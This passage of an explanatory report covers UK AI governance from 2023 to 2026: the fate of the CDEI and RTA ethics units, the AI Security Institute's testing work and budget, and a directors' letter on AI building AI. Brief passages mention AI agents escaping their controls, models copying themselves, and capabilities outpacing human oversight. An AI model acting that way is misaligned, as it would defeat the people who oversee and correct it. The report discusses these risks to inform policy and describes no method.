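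To build a test, researchers turn a worry about a model into tasks with answers they can check. AISI wrote and released a free software framework for this, called Inspect. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a method of scoring the results. To test hacking, researchers might hide a piece of text on a deliberately vulnerable computer, give the model a command line and check whether it finds the text. They usually run a task several times, since a model can succeed once and fail the next time. The score also depends on the tools and time they give the model. A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because an attacker might find a better way to use the model.

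AISI shares its findings with policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and publishes some of its results. Its researchers still study misuse, safeguards and loss of control. Their work on loss of control includes studying whether a model could copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

In results on its home page in October 2026, the AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Developers of closed models can block users who misuse them, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it afterward. The gap is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have before attackers can use a new hacking ability without a developer's supervision.

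AISI came nearest to the RTA's field in its research on society. In a study published in *Science*, it used large experiments to find out what makes conversational AI persuasive. This is close to the subject of the CDEI's 2020 review of online targeting, but further from the question of who gets a job or a loan. Bias was part of AISI's remit in 2024, but none of the seven research areas it listed as examples on its website in 2026 was about bias or discrimination.

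### An invented hiring tool

Suppose that a company builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose language model. The company, the tool and all the results here are invented. An auditor examines 200 applications, 100 from each of two groups. The tool shortlists 40 people from group A and 24 from group B, so the ratio of the selection rates is:

24% ÷ 40% = 0.6

An applicant from group B is three-fifths as likely to reach the shortlist. If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap this wide would arise by chance about two times in a hundred. With 25 applicants in each group and shortlists of ten and six, the ratio would still be three-fifths, but chance could easily explain the gap.

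A ratio of 0.6 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination, because the groups might differ in relevant experience. The auditor could find out more by changing only the names on identical CVs, as Coefficient Systems did.

Meanwhile, AISI gives the underlying model 50 hacking tasks, and it completes 15 (30%). Officials can compare this with earlier models' scores and consider whether the model would be useful to a criminal. They cannot use the result to judge the shortlist, because the test involved no applicants and the score would have been the same if the tool had chosen equal numbers from each group. The auditor cannot tell from the shortlist whether the model could break into a computer, because the tool only uses it to assess CVs.

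The two results can also change independently. If the company hid names and addresses from the model, the ratio might rise to 0.9, but the model would be just as good at hacking. If the developer then released a new version that completed 30 of the 50 tasks, the security risk would probably be greater, but the company would need another audit to find out whether its shortlists had changed. Even if AISI tested the underlying model for bias, the company would still need its own audit, because a model's bias can vary with the job.

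### Staff and money

The CDEI had 29.9 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of March 2023, less than a month before ministers announced the Taskforce, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). A year later the RTA had about 32.9, according to an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament. So the ethics unit did not shrink while the Taskforce grew and became AISI. Most of its decline probably came before March 2023, since the CDEI reported 46 staff in July 2021, although that may have been a headcount rather than full-time equivalents.

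These totals cannot show how staff spent their time. An official who spent the whole summer of 2023 on the Bletchley summit counts the same as one who worked on the ATRS, and the CDEI's board had worried about that kind of shift. Two counts a year apart also cannot show how many experienced people left and how many new people replaced them.

AISI later became much larger. In 2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, about three times the RTA's entire workforce in March 2024. These staff figures are from different years, and in March 2024 AISI was less than five months old. The CDEI's budget of £4.5 million in 2021/22 is only a rough guide to what the RTA cost two years later. Grant funding differed on a similar scale, with more than £15 million for outside research at AISI and less than £500,000 shared among the four fairness projects.

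Some of this difference is reasonable. AISI needs a lot of computing power and has to compete with AI companies for researchers, whereas the RTA could write guidance with a small team. But the RTA's work was cheap partly because it left the checking to others. Its methods could help people only if employers and public bodies used them, and almost a year after ministers made the ATRS mandatory, there were only 33 records.

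## One unit dissolved, the other moved to the Cabinet Office, 2025 to 2026

On 22 January 2025 the RTA announced its break-up in the last post on its blog. DSIT had just enlarged the Government Digital Service (GDS), the civil service's central digital team, and set up an AI Opportunities Unit. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) described how the department would divide the unit's work. GDS took everything that concerned public bodies, including the ATRS. The AI Opportunities Unit took AI assurance and the Manchester Prize, and the researchers who studied public attitudes moved to DSIT's Digital Inclusion team.

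DSIT made the change because it thought specialists in responsible technology should work close to the people bringing AI into use. This made most sense for the ATRS, which departments had been slow to adopt, because GDS already worked with departments on their digital services. The RTA's staff would also sit beside a data ethics team from another central digital office, which did closely related work. Departments published many more records after the move, though this probably had more to do with the new rules.

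The drawback was that no single unit was now in charge of responsible AI. Anyone would have to ask three teams to find out whether a department's algorithm was fair, how the supplier had audited it and what the public thought of it, and each team was inside a unit with a larger job. DSIT promised a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, but GDS was to set it up, so it was unlikely to advise on private companies.

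Nine months later, ministers had trouble explaining where the work had gone. On 20 October 2025 Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, repeated the January list in a written answer to Parliament. Murray (2025) wrote in *Innovation* that the RTA's public-sector work had "joined the expanded Government Digital Service". The next day he was asked how many people in GDS were doing work equivalent to the RTA's. In his answer, republished on Parallel Parliament, he gave no number and wrote that there was "no direct equivalence" between the functions of the RTA and GDS. He added that the RTA had been "disbanded as a distinct directorate" and that other DSIT policy teams had absorbed its functions.

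Both answers could be true if the RTA's former staff worked in mixed teams, because their work would then have joined GDS even though no team there matched the old unit. But the second answer means that the last public staff count is the RTA's from March 2024, so nobody outside government can tell whether more or fewer people have done this work since.

### AISI's new name

Three weeks after the RTA's last post, Peter Kyle, the secretary of state at DSIT, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. A new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study, among other things, how to stop people making child sexual abuse images with AI. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), said that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In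 it, Kyle promised that AISI's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start.

Kyle went further in a written statement on 24 February. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He said that AISI's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that DSIT addressed such issues "in other places". He gave the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance as examples. Kyle (2025) also cited both in a letter that day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee.

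The word "always" does not fit AISI's founding document, in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed bias among AISI's early testing priorities and suggested that AISI's researchers might build tools to check training data for it. But Kyle was right about the emphasis, since bias was never central to the Taskforce's work or AISI's. Most likely, AISI did little with its remit to study bias, so Kyle could remove the remit and still say that the work would stay the same.

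The "other places" Kyle cited were weaker than they sounded. Both the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the work on assurance had been CDEI programmes, and DSIT had broken up the unit that ran them a month before. The Challenge was small and due to end in March, a few weeks after he cited it. That left assurance, which was voluntary for companies and now belonged to a unit for promoting AI. Kyle did not mention the ATRS, although it was the only main CDEI programme that departments had to follow.

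The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, raised this problem when Kyle announced the new name. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Michael Birtwhistle, the institute's associate director, was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from AISI's scope. He said it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan to deal with such harms elsewhere. Kyle's statement ten days later was only a partial answer, because the programme it cited had only a month left to run.

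The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a less fair criticism in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. Kyle had said the laboratory would help assess the dangers of advanced models, which is different from putting them into weapons or intelligence systems. He also did not limit AISI's work to threats from criminals and hostile states. He wrote that risks might also come from the models themselves, and told AISI to test open and closed models from any country.

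### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT the same month. The fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out how DSIT's responsibilities would be divided. The Cabinet Office took AISI, AI strategy and the job of getting the public sector to use AI. DCMS took GDS, telecoms and online safety, and the business department took science and innovation.

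Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, separate from the one Sunak set up in 2023. Like Sunak, he cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. Patrick Vallance, a former science minister and chief scientific adviser, became chair of the new taskforce and reported directly to the Prime Minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would lead it and attend Cabinet. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), AISI would join the Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combined 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office.

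AISI already had a close connection there through Jade Leung, who had been both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In September she gave up these full-time posts for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, thought the reorganisation was a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop conceded that DSIT had at first lacked influence over other departments, but argued that it was just starting to establish itself. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once new computer systems, pay changes and lost productivity are included. DSIT had also been able to consider AI together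 with other technologies and the government's digital strategy. Now the AI minister worked across two departments, and GDS was in neither. Dunlop doubted that moving AI to the centre of government would speed up its use in public services, since GDS had struggled to modernise them when it was in the Cabinet Office.

Dunlop's objection is particularly strong for the RTA's former work. In January 2025 DSIT moved the unit's public-sector specialists into GDS to put them near the people promoting AI. Eighteen months later Burnham moved responsibility for promoting AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office but moved GDS to DCMS, which removed much of the reason for the first move. AISI lost less because it moved as a whole, kept its name and leaders, and ended up nearer to the Prime Minister.

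### Where assurance and transparency went

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) team had joined GDS, so it presumably moved with GDS to DCMS, the department where the CDEI began in 2018. Officials did not mention the standard in the fact sheet.

They did not mention AI assurance either. The AI Opportunities Unit had been responsible for it since January 2025, and AI strategy was moving to the Cabinet Office, so assurance may have moved there too. But part of the AI minister's job was in the business department, which would suit a programme meant to build a market equally well.

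The uncertainty came at a bad time, because DSIT had just started its largest assurance project since the RTA closed. In June 2026 Narayan announced an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. The consortium aimed to make AI auditing a recognised profession. It launched in the week of the reshuffle, and Penketh, BCS's head of policy development, wrote that the organisation was "awaiting official confirmation of where it will sit".

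The consortium came out of a DSIT roadmap for independent AI assurance. Its members are to write a code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. They will also work out what information auditors need from the companies they examine, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. This could be the most useful of the three tasks, since a bias audit depends on the company's data. But the code will be voluntary, and agreeing on what information auditors need will not oblige companies to provide it.

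*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) reported that companies that build, buy and use AI will have a say through an advisory group led by their trade body. Their cooperation is necessary, but it means that the firms being examined will help shape the rules for their examiners. Ministers presented the roadmap largely as industrial policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Parliament that the assurance market could add as much as £18.8 billion to the economy by 2035 if the barriers to its growth were lowered, and promised a fund for new techniques in the eight sectors of the industrial strategy.

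### The letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 about the use of AI to build better AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who question the Prime Minister on behalf of the select committees. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to develop their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up their work. They did not know whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

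They also warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper also attributed to the letter a remark that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham makes that remark himself between two quotations, so the directors may have been more cautious than the headlines suggested.

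Burnham told the MPs that the world was at a tipping point, and credited Sunak with founding AISI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) listed four principles for the compact. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

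Burnham wanted transparency from the companies that build frontier models, whereas the CDEI had asked for it from public bodies. None of his four principles mentions discrimination.

A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced some of its services offline the week before. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He ordered an investigation into the attack and a review of every department's cyber defences, but neither was about how departments' own algorithms treated claimants.

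### What the £500 million pays for

Burnham's office said that the October Budget had put "another £500 million" into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI gets only part of this. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, give the main security items:

| Item | Amount |
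|---|---|
| Detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures | £165 million |
| AISI | £120 million |
| A centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| A National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defence | £60 million |
| A unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their controls | £40 million |
| Cyber security for public services | £24 million |

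These add up to £479 million. Burnham's office probably rounded this total, although it did not mention biosecurity. AISI's £120 million is about a quarter of either figure. It is still a large increase, because the Treasury described it as additional and the June 2025 Spending Review had already given AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

None of the six items is for fairness or algorithmic transparency. The Treasury did promise £10 million a year, more than twice the CDEI's whole budget in 2021/22, to study how AI will change jobs and industry. But that money will pay for research on employment as a whole, not on whether a particular employer's software treats applicants fairly.

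### A tester without legal powers

Burnham's government relies heavily on AISI, which still has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. Labour had once planned to make it an arm's-length body. Soon after taking office in 2024, Kyle told technology companies that a coming AI bill would do this, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Parliament to go further and make AISI a regulator that can set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. It argues that the government has already promised to make AISI a statutory body. But Parliament could make AISI a statutory body to protect it from ministers without making it a regulator or giving it the right to inspect models. Ministers had also dropped a similar promise to the CDEI.

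In 2025, ministers avoided committing to statutory powers for AISI. Asked about them in July, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer in October to a question about binding regulatory functions. This approach suits a hiring tool, since equality and data protection law already apply to the employer. It is much less suited to the dangers AISI studies. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the time to act is before its release, when there is not yet a point of use and no existing regulator is clearly responsible.

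The government has reasons to leave AISI as it is. AISI sees unreleased models because companies choose to show them, and they might share less with an institute that could punish them. Most leading developers are American, so a British regulator could keep a model off the British market but could not stop its development. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. However, a company can withdraw voluntary access, and has most reason to do so when it expects a bad result.

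Ministers' language had changed by October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control. The government was considering how to use its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. But the bill mainly covers essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, and the companies that run their computers. Ministers had not proposed to let AISI demand access to a model or delay its release.

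Burnham did not propose this in November either. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent tests. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would accept Burnham's principles. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly from talking to the companies, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed. Barker (2026) suggested in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that events could overtake Burnham's timetable. Burnham had acknowledged as much to the MPs, saying that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit before it acted.
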